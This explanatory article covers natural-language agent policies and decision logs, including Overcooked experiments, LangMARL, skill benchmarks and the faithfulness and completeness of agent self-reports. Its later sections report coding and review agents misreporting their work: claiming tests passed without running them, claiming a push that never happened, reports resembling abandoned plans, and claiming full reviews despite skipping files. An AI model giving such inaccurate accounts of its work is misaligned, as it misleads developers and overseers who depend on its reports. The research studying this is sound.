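# Do natural-language decision logs help people work with AI agents?

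## What are a language policy and a decision log?

A language policy is a strategy written in ordinary words that a language model reads to choose an AI agent's actions. A decision log is a readable record of what an agent saw, what it chose and the reasons it gave. People who build agents with either often argue that the text lets others oversee the agent, coordinate with it and change its strategy. In making this argument, they conflate several kinds of text and several uses for them.

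### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The rule can be a short list ("if the pot is full, wait") or a long computation, and it can assign probabilities to several actions instead of picking one. A reward is a number the agent receives from its environment after it acts, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reinforcement learning methods improve the agent's policy through trial and error. The agent isn't told whether each action was right or wrong, and a reward may arrive many steps after the action that led to it.

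In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, leave them for 20 time steps, move the soup to a plate and serve it. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever it faces, for example to pick up an onion or a plate. Both cooks receive a reward of 20 for each soup served and nothing for intermediate tasks such as fetching an onion.

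Many agents that play this game have a black-box policy, which is a policy stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, where a person cannot read it. A person can watch the agent's cook walk to the plates, but the network has no line about plates to inspect or correct. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* that such policies are hard to interpret and may act unpredictably with a human partner.

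In a language policy, the strategy is written as text. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da et al., 2026) gives each cook a written strategy. A language model receives this strategy and a description of what the cook can see, and returns an action. Nobody can read the model's weights, but they stay fixed, and editing the strategy changes the cook's behaviour. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the same arrangement for negotiations and competitive games. One action model plays every side, and the sides differ in the roles and strategies it receives as text.

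The idea has also been proposed for agents that do office and programming work. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) proposes using plain text to specify a harness's policy choices, such as when to delegate, how to check a result and when to stop. A harness is the software that surrounds a language model and turns it into an agent.

Sometimes the readable text is only part of the policy. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) have a language model write a rule that summarises what worked, and in some of their tasks the rule then steers a learner whose policy remains numerical. They compare this to a driver who can tell a friend that stop signs in Japan are triangles but cannot put the reflexes of driving into words. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model writes the strategy as a tree of if-then branches and converts the tree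 to program code, which then plays the game on its own. This is also a borderline case of a language policy, because a person can read and edit the policy but no language model reads it during play.

### Four kinds of text

Yao and colleagues describe a failure involving two cooks, Green and Blue. Green puts out plates while Blue lacks the last onion for the soup, so Blue cannot finish cooking and the order fails. Green's choice of a plate instead of an onion can appear in four different texts. The wording in the table is illustrative and assumes the pot has two of its three onions.

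| Text | Author | When | The plate decision in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | A person, or a language model that revises strategies | Before play | "Keep plates beside the pot so that soup goes out without delay." |
| Reasoning text | The agent's language model | Just before the action | "The pot is nearly full. Soup is coming, so I will get a plate." |
| Self-report | The agent's language model | After the round | "I kept the kitchen supplied and supported Blue. One order was late." |
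| Execution log | The game software | As each action happens | "Step 41. Green: interact, plate dispenser. Pot: 2 of 3 onions." |

The policy text helps cause the behaviour because the language model receives it as input at every decision. If someone replaces the line about plates with "bring whatever the pot lacks", the model receives the new text at its next decision, though it may still misread or ignore that instruction.

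Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, is what the model writes before it acts or answers. It includes any plan that an agent announces at the start of a task. Yao and colleagues prompt the model to write a "Thinking" passage and then an "Action". A language model produces each word from the words before it, so the reasoning can influence the action. *Computation, Not Memory (2026)* tested this with pairs of file-handling tasks that differed in whether a file was locked. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. When the experimenters gave it reasoning from the version in which the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs.

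Other experiments suggest that the choice can come before much of the reasoning text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model steer through small grid puzzles and interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it would make. Transplanting reasoning from one decision into another redirected the move, but the preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning and did not change again. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered a model's final answer from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Reasoning text can therefore drive an action, but it can also accompany a decision that the model reached in some other way.

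A self-report is the summary an agent writes of its own work after finishing, so it cannot have caused the actions it describes. It matters because it is often the only thing a busy person reads. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a developer who hands a task to a coding agent, steps away and returns to a message about what the agent did.

The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the execution log, recording each action as it happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore check an agent's plans and reports against it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* also leaves logging to ordinary code, though it moves strategy into text. However, an execution log does not include the reasons for actions. The entry for step 41 shows that Green took a plate while the pot was one onion short, but does not explain the choice.

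Designers can feed any of these records back into the agent, so that the description of one round affects the next. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a language model reads the execution trace between rounds to find the branch of the policy that went wrong.

"Decision log" covers reasoning text, self-reports and lists of actions with reasons attached. It doesn't cover policy text, which exists before any decision is made, or a bare execution log, unless someone annotates it with reasons. Researchers also study post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an agent's behaviour written afterwards, often by a separate system. Such a system might watch Green and write that Green expected soup, but it had no part in the choice and can only infer the reason.

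### Faithfulness and completeness

A decision log can go wrong in its reasons or in its coverage. Faithfulness is the extent to which the stated reasons actually produced the action. Green's stated reason for fetching the plate is that soup is coming. Suppose the pot were empty and everything else in the kitchen stayed the same. If Green still went for the plate, the soup was probably not the reason, and the line about plates in its policy would be a likelier explanation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to self-driving software. If a planner gives a fallen tree as its reason for changing lanes, it should stay in its lane once the tree is gone.

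Foutter and colleagues also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. An AI cook might play better when it writes something down first, even if the text poorly describes how it chose. A higher score after adding reasoning text is therefore weak evidence that the text is faithful.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test relies on a proxy, and different proxies can give different results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a practical test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A partner in a kitchen needs similar help, though an explanation could pass the test while leaving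 out much of how the model reached its choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a developer who trusts an unfaithful account of an error may correct the wrong thing.

Completeness is how much of the agent's activity the account covers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure its opposite, omission, as the share of actions in the execution log that no claim in the self-report refers to. If Green took 60 actions and its report refers to six of them, omission is 0.9. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. The omission matters to a reader if the missing part includes the mistake. Green's self-report contains nothing false about the onion because it never mentions the onion.

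### Three claims and a cost

Put a person in Blue's place, and the general claim about readable agents becomes three claims that need separate tests.

One claim is that logs help people catch mistakes. A supervisor who reads Green's log should spot the wrong choice more often, or sooner, than one without it. An experimenter can test this by giving people logs that contain known errors, then counting the errors each reader finds and the false alarms each reader raises.

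Logs may also help people coordinate during the task. In the middle of a round, Blue should be able to see what Green is about to do and fit in with it. Carroll and colleagues give an example of coordination failing. The best plan is for the person to add an onion while the agent serves a finished soup. The agent assumes the person will follow this plan and heads for a plate, but the person is already reaching for one. A line of text at that moment might prevent the clash. The measure here is the team's score.

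The last is that logs, or the written policies behind them, help people learn or revise strategy. After the round, Blue reads Green's rules and then plays better, or rewrites one of the rules so that Green plays better. To test this, an experimenter would measure performance in later rounds, preferably in a kitchen that neither player has seen.

Authors often present these benefits together. Srivastava and colleagues argue that written rules make agents easier to interpret and to work with, and they run separate experiments on the agents' performance, on whether agents settle on conventions people prefer, and on people who use the rules. Yao and colleagues also list interpretability among their results, but they measure accuracy and reward, and support the interpretability claim with worked examples. High reward shows that language models can use the text, but not whether people can.

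Showing that a log helps with one of these tasks does not show that it helps with the others, partly because people have different amounts of time and need different information. A supervisor can spend ten minutes reviewing step 41. Blue has to watch the kitchen while a soup cooks in 20 time steps, so an explanation that would expose the mistake in a review may be useless during play. To find an error, people need detail about one decision. To coordinate, they need the next action in a few words, and to learn, they need a rule that holds in other kitchens.

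A supervisor looking for the cause of a mistake needs a faithful log. A learner may not, because "bring whatever the pot lacks" is good advice even if Green never follows it. An accurate record of a bad strategy lets a supervisor diagnose the fault but doesn't give a learner a strategy worth copying.

A log can even make matters worse by causing overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output or action when it is wrong. For example, Blue reads "soup is coming", finds it sensible and waits by the pot for an onion that nobody is fetching. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes overreliance from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice, and calls reliance appropriate only when people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. If readers agree with an agent more often once they see its reasons, they may have become better judges or merely more compliant.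 Experiments can tell which only by including cases in which the agent is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is usually unintentional, so asking people whether they trusted the agent too much is unlikely to reveal it.

A decision log also takes time for the agent to write and for a person to read. Zhang and colleagues note that most cooking agents built on language models query the model before every action, which delays each move. Their design puts the strategy into code before play begins, which cut the delay during play by 97.1%. Requiring a readable strategy may also make the agent play worse if the best strategy is hard to put into words, as with the driver's reflexes. A log that helps people a little might still not be worth keeping if it slows the agent or weakens its play.

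Researchers convert results to effect sizes so they can compare benefits and drawbacks across experiments that measure different things, such as errors, soups or test scores. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results spread around the average. If teams with a log serve nine soups on average, teams without one serve eight, and the standard deviation is two soups, the effect size is (9 − 8) / 2 = 0.5. Researchers write it as *d*, or as *g* when they correct for small samples. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

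## How can an agent learn and follow a policy written in words?

A written policy can work alongside numerical learning or replace it. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck, a written rule guides an agent that also keeps its own numerical estimates. In Yao and colleagues' LangMARL, the text is the agent's whole strategy. In both methods, a language model writes the text after looking at earlier attempts, so the agent has to learn a good policy as well as follow one. So far, agents have been much better at following good policies than at learning them.

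### A rule that steers a numerical learner

The bottleneck method builds on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating how much reward each action will lead to. The entry Q(s, a) is the estimated reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random to explore, and it updates the table as rewards arrive.

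Srivastava and colleagues add a language model to this loop:

1. The agent plays for a while, and the software records each episode with its total reward.
2. The language model receives a description of the task, several of the highest-reward episodes and several of the lowest. It writes a rule for getting the high rewards and avoiding the low ones.
3. The agent continues learning, with the rule influencing its choice of actions. After a set number of episodes, the language model writes a new rule from the latest experience.

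The low-reward episodes help the rule-writing model separate what caused success from what merely accompanied it. In one task, a model describes photographs of birds so that an image generator can recreate them. When the rule-writing model was given only successful descriptions, it recommended adding details about the bird's actions, which did not affect the score.

To use the rule, the software has to convert a sentence into numbers. It gives the language model the rule and the current situation, and records the probability that the model assigns to each possible action. Call these probabilities π_L. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

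Q(s, a) + λ log π_L(a | s)

The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability falls. The second term therefore penalises actions that conflict with the rule, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an agent in a maze stands on a blue cell, and its rule is to go right on blue cells. Its own estimates slightly favour going down. The language model gives "right" a probability of 0.90 and each of the other three directions about 0.033.

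| Action | Q | π_L | log π_L | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.105 | 0.489 | 0.499 |
| Down | 0.55 | 0.033 | −3.411 | 0.209 | 0.516 |

The agent follows the rule and goes right when λ is 0.1, but follows its own estimates and goes down when λ is 0.01. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.015, where the penalty equals the 0.05 advantage of going down.

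Hu and Sadigh introduced this formula in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023). In their version a person writes the instruction, which stays the same throughout training. The instruction also affects how the agent corrects its table. After taking action a in situation s, the agent receives reward r, arrives in situation s′ and makes the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′)

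Here a′ is the action that maximises Q(s′, a′) + λ log π_L(a′ | s′), and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. (Srivastava and colleagues print s instead of s′ in the rule term, but Hu and Sadigh's original uses the next situation, where the agent will make the choice.)

The penalty affects which a′ the agent picks, but is not included in the table's entries. Suppose the blue cell is the next situation, r is 0 and γ is 0.9. The agent records 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 when λ is 0.1, and 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 when λ is 0.01. Because the entries remain estimates of reward, the gap between them can grow until it outweighs the penalty if a rule is bad.

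Srivastava and colleagues varied the strength of the rule, λ, between tasks. They set it to 0.25 in a signalling game, while in their mazes it switched between 0 and 1 from step to step. The rule has no influence when λ is 0, but when λ is 1 a confident reading of the rule overrides almost any difference in Q, because no maze reward exceeds 1.

### What the rules changed

In Hu and Sadigh's signalling game, SaySelect, a speaker can see which of five balls earn a reward but can only say a number to a listener, who then picks a ball. Any one-to-one code between numbers and balls can earn the full reward. People prefer the obvious code, in which "3" means ball 3.

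Agents trained with ordinary Q-learning found codes that worked, but did not settle on the obvious human convention, in which the listener chooses the ball with the number it hears. The listener did settle on it when the language model wrote rules. After 6,000 episodes, the similarity between its policy and the convention was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. An early rule was to choose ball 4 on hearing 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a later one was to choose the same number as the partner. Nobody gave the agents this convention, whereas Hu and Sadigh had supplied it as an instruction.

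The language model can describe codes other than the intuitive one. When Srivastava and colleagues tested this by fixing the speaker to a scrambled code, the model wrote rules that matched it, and the listener learned the code faster than a listener given the human instruction to copy the number. Still, the model's own tendencies explain part of the original result. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled good episodes as bad, the resulting policies had a similarity of 0.65 to the human convention, still higher than with no rules at all.

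The maze task tested whether a rule carries over to a new problem. Some cells in each maze had a colour that hinted at the route. Red meant south, and blue meant north and then east. The rules did not speed up learning in the first maze, but in a new maze with the same colour scheme, the agent with rules learned faster than the agents without them. All of the final rules included the red hint, and 60% included the more complex blue one. When the researchers changed what the colours meant, the agent's later rules included the new meaning of red in every trial and of blue in half of them.

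This comparison favours the written rules somewhat, because the ordinary Q-learning agent could not see the colours. Another comparison agent could see them, but it took much longer to learn the first maze. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some other compact summary of experience might bring the same benefit as language. They did not test one, because a numerical summary would need training on many mazes before it meant anything.

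In another test, the language model chose every move from the final rules, without learned Q-values, and solved 0% of mazes within the same time limit. The rules captured the colour hints but not the best move from each cell, which the agent learns by trial and error and stores in its Q-table. The model was Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and far weaker than current models, which might solve the mazes with the same rules. The result is therefore better evidence of gaps in the rules than of the limits of language models.

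In a robot task, the vision-language model Molmo 7B initially had no examples and suggested lifting a paper bag by its handles, which can tear a heavy bag. After it compared successful and failed grasps, its rules shifted towards gripping the body of the bag. Averaged over 20 runs, the robot earned more reward with these rules than with the handle rule or no rule.

### A strategy made only of text

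In LangMARL, language models with different prompts use, assess and rewrite each cook's written strategy. The text has no underlying table of estimates. In the formulas below, πᵢ is the strategy of cook i.

The actor plays the game:

aᵢ = LLM_actor(πᵢ, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ describes what the cook can see, and aᵢ is the action. In *Overcooked*, the action is a subgoal, such as fetching an ingredient, which ordinary software turns into individual moves.

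After a round, the critic reads the complete record, τ, and writes an assessment of each cook:

Cᵢ(τ) = LLM_critic(τ, i)

This step handles credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. In the example of Green's plates and Blue's missing onion, the team's reward indicates only that the order failed. The critic receives information about what both cooks did and attributes the delay to Green. During play, however, each cook acts on its own observations.

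A third prompt turns the assessment into a suggested change, which Yao and colleagues call a "language gradient":

Δᵢ(τ) = LLM_grad(πᵢ, Cᵢ(τ))

For Green, the advice is to work out what Blue needs next and place items accordingly.

The optimiser then rewrites the strategy using the suggestions from K rounds:

πᵢ ← LLM_opt(πᵢ, LLM_agg(Δᵢ(τ₁), …, Δᵢ(τ_K)))

The inner step, LLM_agg, looks for changes that several rounds support, resolves conflicts and discards one-off suggestions. The outer step then applies the remaining changes to the old text.

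The word "gradient" is an analogy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a gradient is a list of numbers showing how small changes to the weights would affect the expected reward. A small enough step in the direction it gives will raise that reward. Following a written suggestion is not guaranteed to do so, because the critic may attribute a failure to the wrong cook, or the optimiser may delete a useful line.

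Yao and colleagues compared LangMARL with other ways of improving an agent's text. In Reflexion, agents write reflections on failed attempts and read them before trying again. TextGrad revises text in response to written feedback, but it assesses the team as a whole instead of each cook separately. The table shows mean rewards in five kitchen layouts after five rounds of training. The baseline is a prompt that never changes.

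| Kitchen | Unchanged prompt | Reflexion | TextGrad | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 73.3 | 138.5 | 85.3 | 148.9 |
| Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 157.8 | 163.8 | 184.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 68.7 | 54.5 | 77.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 226.7 | 204.1 | 230.6 | 244.4 |
| Cramped Room | 126.7 | 151.1 | 131.3 | 171.4 |

LangMARL scored highest in every kitchen. It led the better of Reflexion and TextGrad by about half a soup to one soup, if a soup is worth 20 points as in Carroll and colleagues' original game. The table gives no intervals around these means, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Revising the prompt did not always help. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Reflexion scored 22.6 points below the unchanged prompt.

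The individual assessments appear to help, since scores fell when Yao and colleagues removed them and trained both cooks on the shared reward alone. These games used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and rewards were higher with the newer Gemini 3 Flash. Yao and colleagues expect tasks such as autonomous software development to be harder, because an early mistake may affect hundreds of later steps.

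Written criticism can also be used to train a model's weights. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model predicts in text what will happen after an action, criticises the action using that prediction and proposes a better one. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model produces the better action directly. It also improves the predictions by comparing them with what happened one step later.

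Hong and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Trained this way, the model won 26.0% of games of 20 Questions, compared with 17.2% with PPO and 18.4% with GRPO, two standard methods that learn from numerical rewards. On simulated retail customer service, it scored 0.42, compared with 0.31 with PPO and 0.32 with GRPO. The gains were mostly smaller with the larger QwQ-32B, and the method had no clear advantage in mathematics, where the agent takes only one action. A person can read the criticism during training, but the finished agent has no policy text to edit.

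### Following a good rule is easier than finding one

LangMARL's scores suggest that agents can learn useful text from experience. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) found much less success when they separated the steps involved. They used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and left the weights unchanged. Their main results come from TextWorldExpress, a set of short text games in eight families, including arithmetic, map reading and sorting. In the simplest setup, a model read records of training games and wrote a rule of at most 80 words for each family, which the agent then used in games it had not seen.

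Ray and Goyal ran four tests. The table compares each kind of policy text with a fixed prompt.

| Test | Source of the policy text | Change in success, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | People | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Evidence | Step-by-step records | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Counterfactual | Different actions from the same situation | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
| Search | Repeated revision and selection | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

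The capacity test measures whether an agent can follow a good rule when given one. Human-written rules raised success from 15.6% to 20.6% and shortened games by an average of 2.6 turns. The agents still failed about four games in five. People also supplied the labels that matched rules to types of game, so the test doesn't show whether the agents could find or choose good rules themselves.

The evidence test checks whether the rule-writing model had too little information. One version of the model received the outcome and last 12 actions of each training game, while the other received the observation, action and reward at every step. Rules written from the fuller records were 3.75 points better than those written from the short summaries, but no better than the fixed prompt.

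Even a complete record may not show which decision caused a failure. For the counterfactual test, Ray and Goyal returned the agent to a situation from a failed game and tried a different action to isolate the effect of that choice. The resulting rules again failed to beat the fixed prompt. Knowing that an action was better in one situation is not enough to know when it will be right again.

The search test used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps versions that do well on practice games. GEPA used 642 games to build its policies. Success rose by 3.75 points for Mistral and fell by 1.25 for Qwen. The interval for the two models combined runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of nearly six, so the test was too small to rule out a benefit as large as that of the human-written rules.

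To find out what was wrong with the learned rules, Ray and Goyal examined 32 of them from the evidence test. Only seven were sound, with a recognisable trigger, a usable action and a connection likely to hold in other games. Nine were plausible but too generic to determine the next action. The other 16 were wrong or malformed: nine were wrong about the goal or the cause of success, five relied on details of a particular game, and two could not work as rules. One rule for a coin-finding game depended on an open door to the south, and its action was to take a coin even when none was visible. The audit is only a rough guide, because one person classified the rules and knew which kind of record had produced them.

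Fuller records increased the number of sound rules only from three to four out of 16. The advice to Green to work out what Blue needs next also looks generic by this standard. GPT-4o-mini may not need instructions as specific as the 7B models do, which could partly explain why LangMARL did better.

An agent also has to decide which rules to keep. In the counterfactual test, the software tried each new rule on eight practice games before deciding whether to accept it. It accepted a coin rule that then reduced Mistral's successes from five in 20 games to one, and rejected an arithmetic rule that would have raised them from one to two. The arithmetic results differ by only one game, which also shows how hard it is to judge a rule from a small sample.

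### Do newer models write better policies?

Stronger models might avoid these failures. Much of the recent evidence concerns agent skills, which are folders of written instructions for a type of task. Some skills also include scripts and reference files, so they contain more than policy text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in *SkillsBench*. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents also wrote their own skills. These lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills, while the human-written ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some followed confident but wrong advice. The agents wrote their skills before attempting the task, so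 this experiment does not show how well they learn from experience.

Zhang and Long identified several problems with this benchmark in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026). Four tasks contained placeholder skills, and one harness added 48 built-in skills in most runs. Each condition had at most three runs, so an apparent loss on a single task could easily be chance, though this is less of a problem for the average gain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), a comparison of instruction files for coding agents, is consistent with that gain. It found that files from a project's developers outperformed model-written ones by 7% on average.

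Newer models have learned from experience with better results than Ray and Goyal reported. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted practice tasks, and a language model condensed their successes and failures into a written skill that the agents then used on new tasks. Across five types of task and models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the skill improved performance in 75% of pairings between an agent and a skill-writing model. GPT-5.4 gained an average of 9.7 points on spreadsheet work.

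In the other pairings, performance mostly fell. The share of pairings that did worse reached 47% in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of the small losses may be noise. A model's performance on a task was also a poor predictor of how well it wrote instructions for others. GPT-5.4 had the best starting score on spreadsheets, but the instructions it wrote helped other agents less than those from the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

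*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of transfer. Agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, learned from three related tasks, then attempted new ones that embedded the familiar problem in a larger request, included a misleading shortcut or required several skills together. The agents often improved on the tasks they had practised, but their gains on new tasks were unstable. Records of earlier attempts frequently helped more than the skills distilled from them. Condensing experience into a short procedure can evidently remove information the agent needs, which is a problem for anyone who wants a policy short enough for people to read.

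Experiments with current models in cooking games give no clearer support for self-written advice. In Jiao, Regmi and Qin's *DuoCook* (2026), one vision-language model controls both cooks. Letting the model keep a notebook helped in some cases and hurt in others, with no statistically reliable effect across five models and 20 maps.

Better selection can make the text an agent writes for itself much more useful. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, studied agents that write down lessons after each task. Average success was 54.1 with no lessons, 55.5 with all of them and 53.8 when the agent chose which to keep. The researchers then grouped related lessons, randomly included or omitted each group on practice tasks, and chose which lessons to keep by comparing success with and without each group. This raised average success to 66.9 but required running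 the practice tasks. *NLPG* (2026) describes another system that scores written instructions and gives the agent only the highest-ranked ones for the current type of task.

Reading skills is a much less reliable way to choose between them. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which skill in a pair would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the skills' performance differed by at least five points, it chose the better one only 15.8% of the time. In one pair, the more effective skill described a specific fault and a remedy, such as calculating values in advance when a program will not evaluate spreadsheet formulas, while the weaker one contained general advice about procedure.

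Accuracy rose to 73.8% when GPT-5.4, used in place of a human reader, judged skills by whether they explain how failures happen, give specific actions and list risky actions to avoid. Huang and colleagues derived these three criteria from pairs in the same experiment, so the criteria may work less well elsewhere. The experiment did not test whether people make the same mistake when they approve an agent's rules by reading them.

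## Does the log match what the agent did and why?

A decision log can describe an agent's actions correctly but give the wrong reasons for them, so researchers test the two separately. They measure completeness by comparing the agent's account with the execution log. No equivalent record exists for reasons, so to test faithfulness they have to change something and see how the action and the stated reason change.

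### How much of the work reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured completeness in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. About 83% of the sessions used the Claude Code harness.

Each session can leave a stated plan, an execution log and a self-report (the agent's final message). To compare them, the researchers reduced each to a sequence of action types: READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests), NETWORK (fetching something remote), ORCHESTRATE (managing task lists or other agents) and OTHER. In the formulas below, P is the plan, L is the log, R is the report, and bars around a letter give the number of items in that sequence.

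The formula for omission is:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (actions in L matched by a claim in R) / |L|

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Repair compares the report with the plan and with the log:

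Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates.

| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "I'll read the date parser, fix it and run the tests." | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Execution log | Reads three files, edits the parser, rereads it, edits the settings, reads two more files | READ, READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE, READ, READ |
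| Self-report | "I fixed the date parser and ran the tests." | WRITE, EXECUTE |

The log contains the first two planned steps in order but no test run, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The claim about the parser matches one of the eight actions and the claim about the tests matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Both reported steps appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5.

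In the real sessions, mean omission was 0.906, so a self-report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that happened with the share of actions that were listed. The mean F1 was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. In the example, a list of one WRITE and one EXECUTE would be half right and would cover one action in eight, which also gives an F1 of 0.2. An experienced developer might do better by guessing that the agent read files before editing them, as agents usually do. The researchers told the model not to make such guesses.

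The omission figure depends heavily on the length of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, even a claim such as "I updated every date function", which might cover a dozen edits. Even if all four claims matched different actions, omission would be 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. The figure measures how little detail reports contain, but not whether they leave out what the developer needs. When developers later changed or removed the agent's code, omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher.

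### When the agent leaves its plan

Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later corrected the code, so it was not a sign of bad work. Overall, the agents' reports were no closer to the plan than to the log, with a median repair score of zero. But repair rose with divergence, with a correlation of about 0.55. Reports resembled the log when agents kept to their plans, and resembled the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the agent may build its summary around the plan, or that training favours a coherent story, but their data do not show which explanation is right.

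Part of this relationship follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, including any steps the report shares with the plan, so repair cannot be positive. The highest possible repair score is Div × |P| / |R|, which increases with divergence. The better evidence of drift comes from the sessions with the most divergence, where positive repair scores are possible but not guaranteed. Even there, a log made up of one or two action types will match almost any report poorly. The researchers found that controlling for the lengths of the three records barely changed the result, but length does not measure how varied the actions were.

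### Why false claims are hard to count

In some sessions the agent's report was plainly wrong. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching test files without running any tests. Another told the developer it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how often this happened. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge the rest. This gave a false-claim rate of 35.3%. To check the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these claims as supported by the log, while the researchers accepted 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185, so they drew no conclusions from the 35.3% rate. The hand-coded figure cannot replace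 it, because they chose the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims.

Other researchers have found that language models are too generous as judges. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes judges that treated an agent's confident wording as evidence that it had finished the task. AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, allows a more reliable check because a database shows whether the agent made the requested change. Agents designed to explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Few tasks have such a clear record. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that evidence about unreliable reports from scientific research agents comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single model judge.

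### When is an omission a fault?

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is a fault only when the missing information would change what the reader does next. In the date example, the agent could have written, "I edited the date parser and the settings file, but I did not run the tests." That would lower omission only from 0.875 to 0.75, but the developer would know to run the tests. Listing all six file reads would lower omission much more, but it would help the developer far less.

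Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for an omission that matters. In 1,140 runs across 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the models to process at once. The researchers planted defects in the files to see which defects the agents would report.

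An agent counted as having seen a file if it saw even one line found only in that file. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.

| Coverage and report | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed a file and admitted the gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed a file and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed a file and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

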